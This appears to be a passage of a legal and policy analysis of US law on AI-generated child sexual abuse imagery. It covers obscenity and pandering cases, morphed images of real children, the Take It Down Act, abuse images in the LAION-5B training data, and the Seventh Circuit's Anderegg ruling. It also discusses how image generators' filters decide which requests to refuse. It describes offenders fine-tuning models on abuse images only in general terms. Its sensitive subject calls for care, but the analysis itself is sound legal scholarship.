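Michael Williams challenged the pandering offence after a Secret Service agent met him in an internet chat room in 2004. Williams had offered to trade pictures of children and later posted a link to seven sexual images of real children. Agents found at least 22 more on his hard drives. He pleaded guilty to pandering and possession but kept the right to contest the pandering charge. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that the offence was overbroad and too vague, but the Supreme Court upheld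 it by seven votes to two.

Writing for the majority, Scalia reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect an offer to carry out an illegal transaction, whether or not anyone pays. He thought it would be odd if a government could ban offers to sell drugs but not offers to give them away. He read the list of verbs as covering only speech that accompanies or tries to bring about a transfer from one person to another, so a person may still argue in public that such material should be legal.

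Under this reading, no illegal picture has to exist. Someone who asks an undercover officer for CSAM commits the offence even if the officer has none, and so does someone who advertises a synthetic image as a photograph of a real child. The Eleventh Circuit had worried that the law would punish braggarts and liars. Scalia replied that the government may ban both fraudulent offers and offers of illegal goods, so it may also ban fraudulent offers of illegal goods. A speaker who is mistaken about what he has still commits the offence, like a drug dealer who unknowingly sells a harmless powder.

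The new offence applies only to the person who makes the offer or request, while the 1996 clause also covered later owners of the material.

*553 U.S. 285 (2008)*, a case summary by the Media Coalition, which defends publishers and other media businesses, describes a brief that some of the group's members filed. They feared that the government could punish a company for how it marketed a lawful product. Scalia considered that unlikely for mainstream films, because no reputable distributor would believe, or want customers to believe, that a film showed actual children in real or explicitly simulated sex. He accepted that the offence might cover a documentary with footage of real atrocities against children, but said the film-maker could challenge the law as applied to that film.

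Justice David Souter, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissented. As Scalia summarised their objection, Congress was getting around the protection for virtual images by banning proposals to exchange them. Scalia answered that virtual child pornography would remain available "so long as it is offered and sought as such". That answer is convincing for images that are not obscene, but someone who offers an obscene synthetic picture as synthetic still commits the offence, because the definition of illegal material includes such pictures.

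The decision doesn't establish whether typing a request into an image generator counts as "soliciting." Scalia had in mind a transfer between people, which fits a request to a human seller better than an instruction to software. A prosecutor could argue that the company running the service is the other party. Prosecutors would need this argument mainly when the generator refused, because possession and production charges are usually simpler once it has produced a picture.

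### Can a cartoon be obscene?

Defendants have repeatedly argued that the obscenity offence cannot cover drawings of imaginary people, and courts have repeatedly rejected this argument. In March 2004 a member of the public reported what Dwight Whorley was viewing on a computer at a Virginia state employment office, and staff found that he had printed Japanese-style cartoons of children in sexual scenes with adults. A jury convicted him on 74 counts, which covered 20 cartoons, 14 photographs of real children and 20 text-only emails.

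In *US v. Dwight Whorley* (2008), a Fourth Circuit majority held that § 1466A(a)(1) does not require a real minor. It also rejected Whorley's claim that *Stanley* gave him a right to receive obscene material, because the Supreme Court had repeatedly refused to extend that case to mail or commerce. The emails could also be obscene, because the *Miller* test has never depended on the medium.

Whorley's 20-year sentence is a poor guide to what he would have received for the cartoons alone. He had an earlier CSAM conviction, was under court supervision at the time, and had ignored his probation officer's instructions. His record raised the minimum sentence to 15 years and led the trial judge to exceed it.

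Judge Gregory, dissenting in part in *United States v. Whorley* (2008), would have reversed the convictions for the cartoons under § 1466A and for the emails. He read the obscenity offence as covering only pictures of actual children. He also asked whether Vladimir Nabokov could have been convicted for emailing passages from *Lolita*, according to a case summary by Stanford CIS (2009), the law school's internet and society centre. The majority upheld the email convictions without examining the emails for literary or artistic merit, according to the same summary.

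Hall and Carpenter later defended a similar reading of the statute. They argued that federal law defines a minor as a "person" under 18, and that a cartoon character is not a person. In their view, Congress said the minor need not exist only to spare prosecutors from proving a child's name and date of birth. The text makes this hard to accept, because Congress used different words for that narrower rule elsewhere. In its definition of an "identifiable minor", used for morphed images, it wrote that prosecutors need not prove the minor's "actual identity", whereas in § 1466A it wrote that the minor need not exist.

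Their client, Eddie Seaton, was a patrol officer in Little Rock, Arkansas. Investigators searching his computer found three anime images of boys in sexual scenes with a woman, and about 300 CSAM images among deleted files. A jury convicted him in May 2023 of receiving the anime images and possessing the CSAM, and the judge sentenced him to 84 months in total.

In October 2025, the Eighth Circuit upheld both convictions in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* in an unsigned opinion. The court held that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children". It said the 2002 ruling did not help Seaton because the law in that case had not required obscenity. It relied on its 2019 decision in *United States v. Buie*, which had rejected a facial challenge to the possession half of the obscenity offence for the same reason.

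Seaton asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and it refused on April 20, 2026 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026, under No. 25-7088). The refusal leaves the appeals courts' rule in place, but it sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agreed with the Eighth Circuit.

Even a win for Seaton might not have helped people who make realistic AI images. Hall and Carpenter stressed that his pictures were obviously cartoons, and they accepted that the government may have an interest in prosecuting AI images that nobody can tell from photographs. A court persuaded by that distinction would have protected crude drawings but still allowed prosecutions over photorealistic pictures.

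### What the jury has to decide

A list of forbidden content cannot settle whether a work is obscene. Jurors use community standards to judge only prurient appeal and offensiveness and, as Hall and Carpenter note, not serious value. A work that most local people dislike can therefore still be protected, and a finding of serious value is enough for an acquittal.

Appeals courts usually defer to the verdict. The judges in *Seaton* asked only whether a reasonable jury could have found the images obscene, so their decision does not require another jury to convict over the same images. But judges sometimes overrule a jury. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction for showing the Hollywood film *Carnal Knowledge* because no jury could properly have found it obscene.

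Suppose an artist draws a memoir about surviving childhood abuse, and one page includes a sexual scene with the narrator as a child. If the page only implies what happened, it may not show sexually explicit conduct, which would end the case. If the page is explicit, jurors applying the obscenity test must consider the whole book, and a serious memoir should pass because of its literary value, even if the prosecutor focuses on that page. The "indistinguishable" clause would not apply because the page is a drawing. The artist would have less certainty under the serious-value offence, because Congress did not say there that the page must be judged as part of the book.

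An anatomical illustration in a child health textbook would normally fall outside all these offences because, even if it shows the body in detail, it does not show a sexual act or a lascivious display. If a prosecutor convinced a court otherwise, the illustration's scientific value would be a further obstacle to conviction. The publisher's legal risk is small, though a program that looks for nudity and youth could easily flag the picture.

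If a photorealistic image shows an apparent child in an explicit sexual scene and has no story, caption or other context, the image is the whole work, and nothing around it could supply literary or scientific value. Most juries would probably find it prurient and offensive without much debate. The "indistinguishable" clause would also apply, so a prosecutor could bring a charge without relying on obscenity, and the defendant would have to prove that no actual minor was used.

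A generator's filter has to accept or refuse a request long before a jury could consider any of this. When the memoir's author asks for one panel, the book may not exist yet. Someone with no book in mind could type the same words, or claim to be writing one, and the filter has no reliable way to check. Two identical pictures can even differ in legal status because one appears in a serious work and the other stands alone. The filter also can't determine which community's standards would apply, because that depends on where a prosecutor might bring the case.

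Better image recognition could improve estimates of a person's apparent age and of how explicit a scene is, but analyzing a picture can't reveal the rest of an unfinished book. Fictional characters would still be hard to judge because, as Hall and Carpenter point out, an artist can draw an adult who looks young or a being who is not human.

In practice, a filter has to use a simpler rule, such as refusing every sexual image of an apparent minor. For realistic pictures without context, that rule would probably match most jury decisions. It would make more mistakes with memoirs, drawn fiction, medical images and adults who look young. A company can choose to accept those mistakes, but a legislature that mandated the rule would be requiring the company to block some speech that a jury would have to protect.

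### State laws follow different models

Most states have also extended their criminal laws to AI-generated images, though the wording varies. Texas's SB 20, in force since September 2025, covers obscene visual material that appears to show a child under 18, whether the image shows a real child, is a cartoon, or was made with AI. The words "appears to" are less of a problem in the Texas law than in the 1996 federal law, because a prosecutor must also prove that the material is obscene. Possession at home may still raise a separate question under *Stanley*.

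Alabama's 2024 law instead extends the state's CSAM offences to images virtually indistinguishable from those of a real minor, similar to the federal clause in § 2256. This approach makes cases easier to prosecute, because prosecutors don't have to address community standards or artistic value, but it carries a greater constitutional risk. If the law covers a picture that is not obscene and involves no real child, a defendant can rely directly on the 2002 decision, and the state has to argue that the picture's realism justifies a different result. California's AB 1831, also passed in 2024, added digitally altered and AI-generated matter to existing offences.

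A drafter who wants a law to survive would do better to require obscenity, as Texas does. Prosecutors would then have to prove obscenity in every trial, but judging by the federal cases, that burden is modest for the pictures that worry lawmakers most.

### Should prosecutors use obscenity law more?

The case for using obscenity law more is mostly practical. Prosecutors don't have to argue over whether the child is real, and they don't need the Supreme Court to change its position. Hall and Carpenter, who were trying to get the offence struck down, wrote that most judges and juries would find the vast majority of sexual images of children obscene. If they are right, the government can already use obscenity law to punish the distribution of nearly all the synthetic images that the 1996 Act was meant to stop.

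Hall and Carpenter drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if juries will call every such picture obscene, the protection the Court recognised in 2002 means nothing. That goes too far, because the serious works Kennedy gave as examples would still be safe under *Miller*, and a picture that fails all three parts of the test was never protected.

Their complaint about uncertainty is stronger. An artist or bookseller can learn whether a borderline work is obscene only by risking a trial, and someone convicted of receiving or distributing it faces at least five years in prison. Many people would rather abandon the work than take that risk, even if a jury would probably acquit them. Gregory's question about *Lolita* illustrates the problem. Nabokov would very likely win, but a less famous writer without a publisher's lawyers might not want to risk a trial.

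Prosecutors may have limited this problem so far by choosing defendants with other evidence against them. Whorley and Seaton were both convicted over images of real children as well as cartoons. Handley was convicted over cartoons alone, and the government settled for a plea to possession after losing part of its case. Three prosecutions are too few to establish a pattern, but wider enforcement against synthetic images would probably produce more cases like Handley's, in which the jury has no other evidence and must decide only whether the pictures are obscene.

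## When does an AI image count as involving a real child?

If a generated picture involves a real child, *Ferber*'s reasoning may apply, which would let the government ban the picture without proving it obscene. A picture might involve a real child because people can recognise the child in it, or because the model that made it was trained on images of abuse. Federal appeals courts have been ruling on cases about recognisable children since at least 2005. The argument about training data is newer and comes mostly from scholars and campaigners.

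### Who counts as an identifiable minor

The federal ban on morphed images, 18 U.S.C. § 2256(8)(C), covers any picture "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court did not review this clause in 2002, and Congress kept its wording in the PROTECT Act, as the Second Circuit noted in *United States v. Hotaling* (2011).

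A person counts as an identifiable minor if they were under 18 when the picture was made, or if the maker used an image of them as a minor. They must also be recognisable from their face, their likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. Pfefferkorn (2024) notes in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the picture need not be photorealistic. Because the clause says "created" as well as "modified", it could also cover a picture generated from a written description of a real classmate, if people would recognise her.

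The definition has some odd results. An adult celebrity whom a user makes look like a child falls outside both halves if the user works only from photographs taken in adulthood. But the definition could cover an abuse survivor who draws a memoir, if she bases an explicit panel on her own childhood photograph and readers can recognise her. The clause has no exception for consent or serious value, though she would have a strong as-applied challenge because she is the only child depicted.

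The image must also show sexually explicit conduct. Over eleven days around New Year 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated an estimated three million sexualised images. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), classes about 23,000 of them as CSAM. Pfefferkorn's *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026) describes users who asked Grok to strip real women and children "down to bikinis (or worse)". An ordinary picture of a child in a bikini shows neither a sexual act nor a lascivious display, so some of these edits may fall outside the federal definition, even though the child is real and the picture may hurt them.

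A generator can also produce a face that resembles a real child by chance. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) observe in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that official guidance does not specify how close a likeness must be before a person counts as identifiable. They cite a study that used similarity scores to match synthetic faces to real ones in the training data. People who checked the matches judged that some of the faces were not alike. A user who got a real child's face by accident could also argue that he had not knowingly made a picture of that child.

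### How the appeals courts have ruled

John Hotaling put the faces of six girls onto sexual pictures of adult women. He had copied one girl's photographs from a computer he was repairing for her family, and his daughters and their friends had taken the others. He argued that no child had taken part in anything sexual and that the images merely recorded his fantasies. The Second Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect the pictures because they affected the interests of actual minors. The girls risked damage to their reputations and suffered from knowing that a trusted adult had exploited their images.

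There was no evidence that Hotaling had shared anything, but he had labelled many of the files with the girls' real first names and formatted them for a website. The judges said this especially concerned them. A later defendant could therefore argue that purely private pictures are different.

Dean Boland, a lawyer and technology expert, made morphed images from stock photographs of two girls, aged five and six, to help defendants in CSAM cases. He displayed them in three criminal proceedings because he wanted to show that nobody could tell from a picture alone whether the child was real. The girls' parents sued, and a judge awarded each girl $150,000, the minimum under the statute. The Sixth Circuit upheld the award in *Doe et al. v. Boland* (2012). It compared the girls' injury to defamation and held that the injury began when Boland created the images, even if the girls never saw them.

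The Sixth Circuit also reasoned that morphed images have little expressive value, because an artist can always get the same effect with an adult actor or a virtual child. This argument depends on those substitutes staying legal, so it supports a ban on using real children's faces but not one that also covers fully synthetic images.

Jeffrey Anderson sent his 11-year-old half-sister a sexual picture of two adults, with her face in place of the woman's. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit declined to treat the picture as unprotected speech. It relied on *United States v. Stevens* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on videos of animal cruelty and explained that CSAM is unprotected because it is tied to a crime, the abuse of the child who appears in it. No one had abused a child to make Anderson's picture. In *United States v. Bach* (2005), by contrast,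 the Eighth Circuit had denied protection to a picture that combined one boy's face with another boy's body, because the original photograph recorded the second boy's abuse.

The Eighth Circuit then applied strict scrutiny but still upheld Anderson's conviction. A morphed image itself harms the child it shows, whereas the harms the government alleged in Ashcroft depended on someone committing a later crime. The judges saw no less restrictive way to protect the girl than to forbid Anderson to send the image, and they thought it irrelevant that the image was unconvincing or that he had sent it only to her.

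The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Mecham* (2020) sided with the Second and Sixth Circuits. Clifford Mecham had more than 30,000 files that combined his granddaughters' faces with adult pornography, and prosecutors charged him only with possession. Judge Gregg Costa held that morphed images are unprotected because they show an identifiable child, whose reputation and emotional health they damage. He noted that *Stevens* discussed CSAM in one paragraph and did not mention either harm. He also argued that CSAM law has long covered pictures that record no sexual abuse, such as those a man took of his stepdaughters with a hidden bathroom camera. Those older bans would also be in doubt if *Stevens* had limited the unprotected category to records of abuse. The Supreme Court declined to hear Mecham's appeal.

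Costa argues convincingly that abuse is not necessary, but a hidden camera still records a real child's body, while Mecham's files recorded only adults' bodies. His result is also hard to reconcile with *Ferber*'s sentence about depictions that do not reproduce a live performance. The Eighth Circuit's approach avoids this problem and still allows punishment for distributing the picture.

### Private possession

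The two approaches could lead to different results for someone who makes a morphed image and never shows it to anyone. Mecham argued that a ban on possession would fail strict scrutiny because distribution causes most of the damage to a child's reputation. The Fifth Circuit did not have to decide whether he was right, since it held the images unprotected. In a footnote, it left open whether a privacy claim like the one in *Stanley* might protect a person who merely possesses them. New Hampshire's highest court held in 2008 that the state could not punish possession of morphed images.

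Pfefferkorn agrees that the argument from harm is weaker if nobody shares the image and the child does not know about it. Hotaling and Mecham were both convicted of simple possession of morphed images, although she also wrote that federal law does not punish it.

Jason (2025), in a note for the *Alabama Law Review*, tries to close this gap by arguing that a sexual image of an identifiable child violates the child's dignity, regardless of the image's quality or whether the child ever learns of it. That argument would justify a ban on possession, but the Supreme Court's CSAM cases rest instead on abuse, harm to reputation and emotional injury. *Stevens* also makes it hard to add a category of unprotected speech merely because it has little value and causes harm.

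*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) takes a more sceptical view. It discusses AI-generated sexual images of real people in general, and argues that they do not assert that the person did what they show or expose private material obtained from that person. This is a good answer to the comparison with defamation if the picture is obviously fake, but it is weaker when a realistic, unlabelled picture circulates at a school. It also does not answer the Eighth Circuit, which relied on the child's distress, not on whether anyone believed the picture.

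The circuits' disagreement matters for a refusal mandate because a generator refuses before anyone distributes an image. In the Second, Fifth and Sixth Circuits, a state could defend a mandate limited to morphed images of children as a restriction on unprotected speech. In the Eighth Circuit, the state would probably have to show that refusal is necessary to prevent the harm. Minnesota, which has passed a law against nudification services, is in the Eighth Circuit.

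### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI forgeries. If a forgery shows a minor, consent is irrelevant, but the prosecutor has to prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, well below the maximum for distributing CSAM.

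The Act covers some pictures that the CSAM definition does not. It applies to nudity as well as sexual conduct, so a nudified school photograph can qualify even if the pose is not lascivious. But it covers a forgery only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from an authentic picture, whereas § 2256(8)(C) also covers crude composites.

Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that mainly host their users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. The request must come from the person in the picture or someone acting for them, so the procedure cannot be used for images of a child who does not exist.

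As Mai and colleagues note, the Act does not punish creation or possession. A teenager who nudifies a classmate's photograph and keeps the result has not violated the Act, although he may have violated CSAM law. If he posts the image, he may be guilty of a crime, and the platform must remove it when the classmate asks. But the Act does not require an image generator to refuse his request, or a request from the next person who uploads the same photograph.

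A child's classmates and relatives can cause much of this harm. Mai and colleagues cite a study of nudification requests on the message board 4chan in which 55.8 percent of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. Hotaling, Anderson and Mecham also used pictures of children they knew. Removal within 48 hours may come too late for these victims, because a picture can get around a school in that time.

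### What researchers found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a popular collection of training data, lists more than five billion links to pictures, with captions, but does not store the pictures. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, published a study of how much CSAM those links led to. His team compared digital fingerprints of the linked pictures with those of known CSAM, so the researchers did not have to view the pictures. Child-protection organisations confirmed matches.

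Pfefferkorn, who worked at the same observatory, reports that the dataset contained links to at least 1,000 instances of known CSAM. Fingerprinting detects only images that investigators have already catalogued, so the true number was probably higher.

The organisation behind the LAION-5B dataset took it offline, but other people already had copies, and removing a dataset does not change models already trained on it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that an updated version of the dataset followed in 2024. It also reports that early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight generator, were trained on data that included some illegal material, and that older unfiltered models are still available.

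The CSAM in LAION-5B appears to have been included unintentionally, but other people have deliberately trained models on such material. Pfefferkorn describes evidence that offenders have retrained generators on photographs of known victims to make new pictures of them. They can do this with small, easily shared add-on files that adjust an existing model.

### Does training on abuse images taint the output?

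The federal definition of CSAM includes any picture whose production involves the use of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Under that definition, Pfefferkorn argues, producing a new sexual picture of a child with a model trained on CSAM arguably involves the use of the children in the training images. If so, Justice Kennedy's premise that producing a virtual image creates no victims is false for images from such a model.

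Pfefferkorn connects the output of a model trained on abuse images to *Ferber* in two ways. Training depends on the continued circulation of those images, which harms the children again. And if people trade CSAM to train models, their demand could give abusers a reason to produce more. She concludes that the government could probably ban sexual images of children made by such a model, even if they are not obscene and show nobody recognisable. A concurring opinion in the Seventh Circuit's *Anderegg* decision also mentions training data.

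A stronger version holds that every output of a model trained on CSAM derives from abuse, which would include landscapes and birthday cards. Pfefferkorn asks how far the First Amendment allows *Ferber* to extend to pictures that have no visible connection to children or sex, and calls this a new conundrum. Limiting the rule to sexual pictures of children would avoid absurd results, but that limit depends on what a picture shows, while Kennedy read *Ferber* as depending on how a picture was made. A court would therefore have to explain why the same training removes protection from one output and not another.

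Causation is a bigger problem, because the confirmed CSAM in LAION-5B was roughly one link in five million, and a model trained without it might have produced much the same picture. In Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, a speaker explains that public models learned from a great deal of explicit material and from pictures of children, and that the two overlapped only "in some cases". A model may therefore be able to generate sexual images of children without having learned from any abuse images. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* says that many generated abuse images come from open-source models with real abuse images in their training data. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that those images made a difference to any particular output.

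The argument about markets also fits LAION-5B badly, because an automated program collected its links and nobody had to pay or encourage an abuser. The claim that training harms the children again is more plausible, since survivors may suffer from knowing that software learned from their abuse. But unlike a new copy of the original photograph, the generated picture may reveal nothing about any particular child.

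Some lawyers might argue that the model itself contains the images. Under Justice Department guidance, data that can be converted into a picture is equivalent to the picture, which prevents people from hiding CSAM in compressed files. Mai and colleagues doubt that this argument works for most models, because a model, unlike a compressed file, does not correspond exactly to one picture. They cite an experiment in which researchers looked for 350,000 of the most often repeated training pictures and recovered near copies of only 109. A picture that appeared only once is probably even harder to recover.

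Even if a court accepted the theory, prosecutors would have to prove what the model was trained on. Researchers have developed tests for whether a given picture was in a model's training data, but Mai and colleagues report that these tests do not consistently keep false positives low enough for use in court. The tests also require the investigator to know which picture to look for. Prosecutors would then have to prove what the defendant knew. Someone who downloads a picture may not know which model produced it, and most people who used a general-purpose generator in 2023 did not know what was in its training data.

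These objections are much weaker against a model that someone deliberately fine-tuned on CSAM. Abuse images then make up much of the add-on file's training data, so they probably do affect the output. The tests work better on such small files, and the person who trained the file knew what went into it. Pfefferkorn proposes that Congress ban knowingly distributing such tools while exempting people who did not know about the training data. The argument becomes less useful as developers clean their data, because prosecutors cannot trace a model's output to abuse images it never learned from.

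### Which requests can the government ban for these reasons?

An AI image most clearly involves a real child when a user uploads a real child's photograph, or gives a real child's name, and asks for a sexually explicit picture in which people would recognise that child. Three appeals courts treat such a picture as unprotected speech, and the Eighth Circuit has upheld punishment for distributing one. This remains true if the user claims the picture is for a novel or a court exhibit, and Boland was held liable despite his good intentions.

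The government can also clearly ban requests to alter an existing CSAM image, even if the user wants the child's face replaced. The original still records the abuse of a real child, which was decisive in *Bach*. If a user asks for a sexual picture of a child from a model they know was trained on CSAM, the government can probably ban that too, though it would have to rely on Pfefferkorn's argument rather than an appeals court's ruling.

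If someone asks a general-purpose model for a sexual picture of an invented child, neither reason clearly applies, and the government would have to rely on obscenity law.

An operator can apply the rule about real children more easily than the obscenity test, because it often has both the uploaded photograph and the request. But it may not be able to tell whether the person in the photograph is 17 or 19. It could avoid judging age by refusing to make a sexual image from any real person's photograph, but it would then also refuse adults who want such images of themselves.

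## Do realistic AI images change the 2002 rule?

When a general-purpose generator makes a sexual picture of an invented child, the government usually has to rely on obscenity law. In August 2026, in *United States v. Anderegg*, the Seventh Circuit held that the government could not use that law to punish a man for keeping such pictures at home, even if they were obscene and looked like photographs. The judges applied Supreme Court decisions from 1969 and 2002 but said they had misgivings about the result, and two of the three asked the Supreme Court for guidance.

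### The charges against Steven Anderegg

In October 2023, Meta reported to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's CyberTipline that an Instagram user had apparently sent AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor's account. Investigators linked the sender's account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Holmen, Wisconsin, and searched his home and devices. They found more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of which showed child sexual abuse, according to a court filing cited by The Independent. The government alleges that he made them on his own laptop with Stable Diffusion.

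When the Justice Department announced Anderegg's arrest in May 2024, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". But prosecutors charged him under § 1466A, the obscenity offence, which does not require a real child. The four counts were for producing, distributing and possessing the images, and for transferring them to a minor under 16. The government later conceded in court that the charged images do not show an actual child and that it could not link them to one.

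Anderegg asked the trial court to dismiss the possession count, claiming a right to possess and produce obscene material in his home. Chief Judge James Peterson agreed about possession and dismissed that count, but kept the other three. The government appealed before trial, so no jury had yet decided what Anderegg did or whether the images were obscene. The Seventh Circuit took the allegations as true for the appeal. Because Anderegg challenged the possession offence only as applied to him, the court did not strike down the offence as a whole.

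### Why *Stanley* covers a picture on a laptop

The government argued that *Stanley*'s protection for the home did not apply because Anderegg's pictures were linked to interstate commerce. It planned to prove at trial that his computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Supreme Court decisions after *Stanley* gave this argument some support by holding that a person's right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to buy it, import it or carry it across state lines.

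The Seventh Circuit answered that those decisions all involved moving or transferring obscene material, while this count would punish Anderegg for what he kept at home. The government had conceded at oral argument that it would rely on home possession alone. Peterson had also pointed out that the films in *Stanley* almost certainly crossed state lines, which made no difference to the Supreme Court. The appeals judges added that Congress probably included the commerce requirement to establish its power to legislate, since it has no general power to punish crimes. The requirement therefore has little to do with what makes the conduct wrong.

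This part of the ruling is persuasive. Nearly every computer contains parts from another state or country, so the government's argument would have left *Stanley* with almost no effect on federal prosecutions. But if prosecutors can show that someone downloaded an obscene picture from a website, they can still charge him with receiving it, because *Stanley* does not protect receipt.

The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material involving adults. It cited *Williams*, the 2008 pandering case, in which the Supreme Court said that the government may not criminalise "the mere possession of obscene material involving adults". The Seventh Circuit read that statement as contrasting CSAM with obscenity in general, and declined to parse a judicial opinion as if it were a statute. It concluded that the *Stanley* ruling depended on the location of the films rather than their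 content.

This conclusion is less secure than the one about commerce. The *Stanley* Court did not consider obscene images of children, and the *Williams* Court chose the word "adults". A lower court had good reason not to create an exception from one passing phrase, but the Supreme Court could adopt that exception without overruling either case.

### The 2002 answers, applied again

Neither *Osborne* nor the 2002 decision covers Anderegg's alleged images, which are both synthetic and obscene. *Osborne* allows a ban on home possession when the children are real, and the 2002 decision protects synthetic images that are not obscene. A footnote in *Stanley* left open whether "compelling reasons" could override the right to keep certain material at home, so the Seventh Circuit considered whether the government had offered any. It found that the government was repeating arguments that had failed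 in 2002.

One of these was that abusers use such images to groom children. The judges accepted that abusers do this with obscene images, and that realistic AI pictures may become more dangerous than the cartoons and video games Justice Kennedy had mentioned. But they considered themselves bound by his answer that a government may not ban speech because it makes a later crime more likely. Prosecutors can respond to this danger without a possession offence. Anderegg, for example, still faces a charge of sending images to a minor.

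The government also argued that AI images may make sex with children seem normal to the people who view them. The 2002 decision had left the government free to return with better evidence of a link to abuse, but the Seventh Circuit compared the government's new brief with its earlier one and found that it only repeated the same claims. The judges also quickly dismissed the argument that a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, because the Supreme Court had already rejected it.

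Finally, the government argued that if people may keep synthetic images at home, someone with real CSAM can claim that it is synthetic, and investigators may spend time looking for children who do not exist while real victims wait. The judges treated this as the argument the Supreme Court had already rejected. They quoted the Court's statement in *Paxton* that precedents "do not cease to be precedential simply because technology has changed so dramatically".

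A possession ban would do little to reduce wasted searches, which are a somewhat different concern from proof at trial. Investigators who find a realistic picture have to check whether the child is real, even if a synthetic picture would also be illegal. A ban would save them time only if it led people to make fewer synthetic pictures, and federal law already punishes people who produce obscene ones.

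The Seventh Circuit's use of the 2002 answers has a weakness. Kennedy was explaining why Congress could not ban protected speech, but obscene pictures are not protected, so his reply about proof does not fully answer the government's argument about an offence limited to obscenity. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged that limit but said little about why it made no difference.

*Stanley* itself supports the result better, because the Court there rejected similar arguments about crime and proof for films it assumed were obscene. But the problems of proof differ. Georgia had trouble proving what an owner meant to do with his films, while a prosecutor with a realistic AI image may have trouble proving that a child was abused at all. That difference is the government's best argument for changing the rule.

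### Does viewing lead to offending?

The Seventh Circuit judges looked at some of the research themselves and called the results "inconclusive" in a footnote. The most worrying figure came from the US Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines. In a 2021 study, the Commission found that 43.9 percent of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during that offence.

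The footnote also included more reassuring findings. In 2012 the same agency reported that, according to most of the research then available, viewing CSAM does not cause people with no other risk factors to commit sex offences. It also cited research on offenders already rated as low risk, among whom the frequency of pornography use did not appear to predict reoffending. In a 2009 paper, Kevin Williams and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether sexual fantasies encourage people to act, replay what they have already done, or come from something else that also drives the behaviour, such as a strong sex drive.

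The 43.9 percent figure can't show that viewing causes abuse. It covers only people who were caught and then sentenced in federal court, and police may be more likely to find a collector who has also done something else. Some of the conduct came before the possession offence, so it may have come before the viewing too. The figure gives investigators a good reason to look closely at anyone they catch with CSAM, but a court deciding whether to allow a ban needs evidence about whether viewing causes abuse.

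None of these findings is about people who view only synthetic images, and even the newest predates the wide use of AI image generators. Such images might encourage some viewers to offend, or some people might use them in place of real CSAM, but the footnote cites no direct evidence for either possibility. Under the 2002 decision, the government has to show the connection between the images and offending, so it loses as long as the evidence is inconclusive, even though a legislator might reasonably want to act before researchers settle the matter.

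### What the ruling leaves illegal

Anderegg still faces the production, distribution and transfer charges, and the ruling does not protect morphed images of real children. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026), a statement by the child-protection group PACT, accurately describes the ruling as covering home possession of images that do not depict "a particular child".

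Oddly, a generator user may have a right to keep an obscene picture that he had no right to make. If prosecutors can prove that he generated it, they can charge him with production instead of possession. The ruling therefore mainly helps people who have an obscene synthetic picture at home when nobody can prove how they got it.

The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether *Stanley* also protects someone who makes an obscene picture at home and shows it to nobody, because the government had appealed only the dismissal of the possession count. A private drawing is close to a private thought, but the *Stanley* Court limited its holding to "mere possession". If a jury convicts Anderegg of production, he could raise the question on appeal.

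His case also does not protect a company that supplies the picture. The Seventh Circuit repeated the Supreme Court's rule that a right to possess obscene material at home does not include a right "to have someone sell or give it to others". An operator that generates an obscene image on its servers and sends it to a user therefore could not defend itself with the user's right to keep it. Anderegg allegedly ran the model on his own laptop, so no operator supplied his pictures.

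Prosecutors have already won convictions for making such images. In June 2026 a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man of using AI to produce obscene images and of receiving CSAM. According to the Justice Department (2026), he used an image-generation website to depict female celebrities as minors suffering sexual abuse. If he started from pictures of the women as adults, the ban on morphed images may not have covered his images, but obscenity law did.

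### Other courts may disagree

A federal trial court in Ohio reached a different conclusion before the Seventh Circuit ruled. Cody Prater asked it to dismiss charges of receiving and possessing obscene AI-generated images, as well as real CSAM. The court refused, holding that the First Amendment does not protect possessing or receiving obscene AI images of child sexual abuse, according to the Justice Department's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*. A jury convicted Prater on all four counts in February 2026.

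Ohio is in the Sixth Circuit, where courts do not have to follow *Anderegg*. If Prater appeals and the Sixth Circuit upholds his conviction for possession, its ruling could directly conflict with *Anderegg*, which would make Supreme Court review more likely. But the Sixth Circuit could also avoid a conflict by relying on differences between the cases. Prater had videos of real children being abused, and prosecutors charged him with receiving images as well as possessing them.

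In the same press release, a Homeland Security official said the verdict showed there was "no distinction under the law" between real CSAM and AI-generated images. That was already wrong in February, because prosecutors must prove obscenity when the child is invented but not when the child is real. The law in the Seventh Circuit now also treats the two differently for possession at home.

The Eighth Circuit's earlier decisions do not necessarily conflict with *Anderegg*. In *Buie*, the court rejected a facial challenge to the possession offence, but a law that survives such a challenge can still be unconstitutional in a particular case. Seaton was convicted of receiving anime images.

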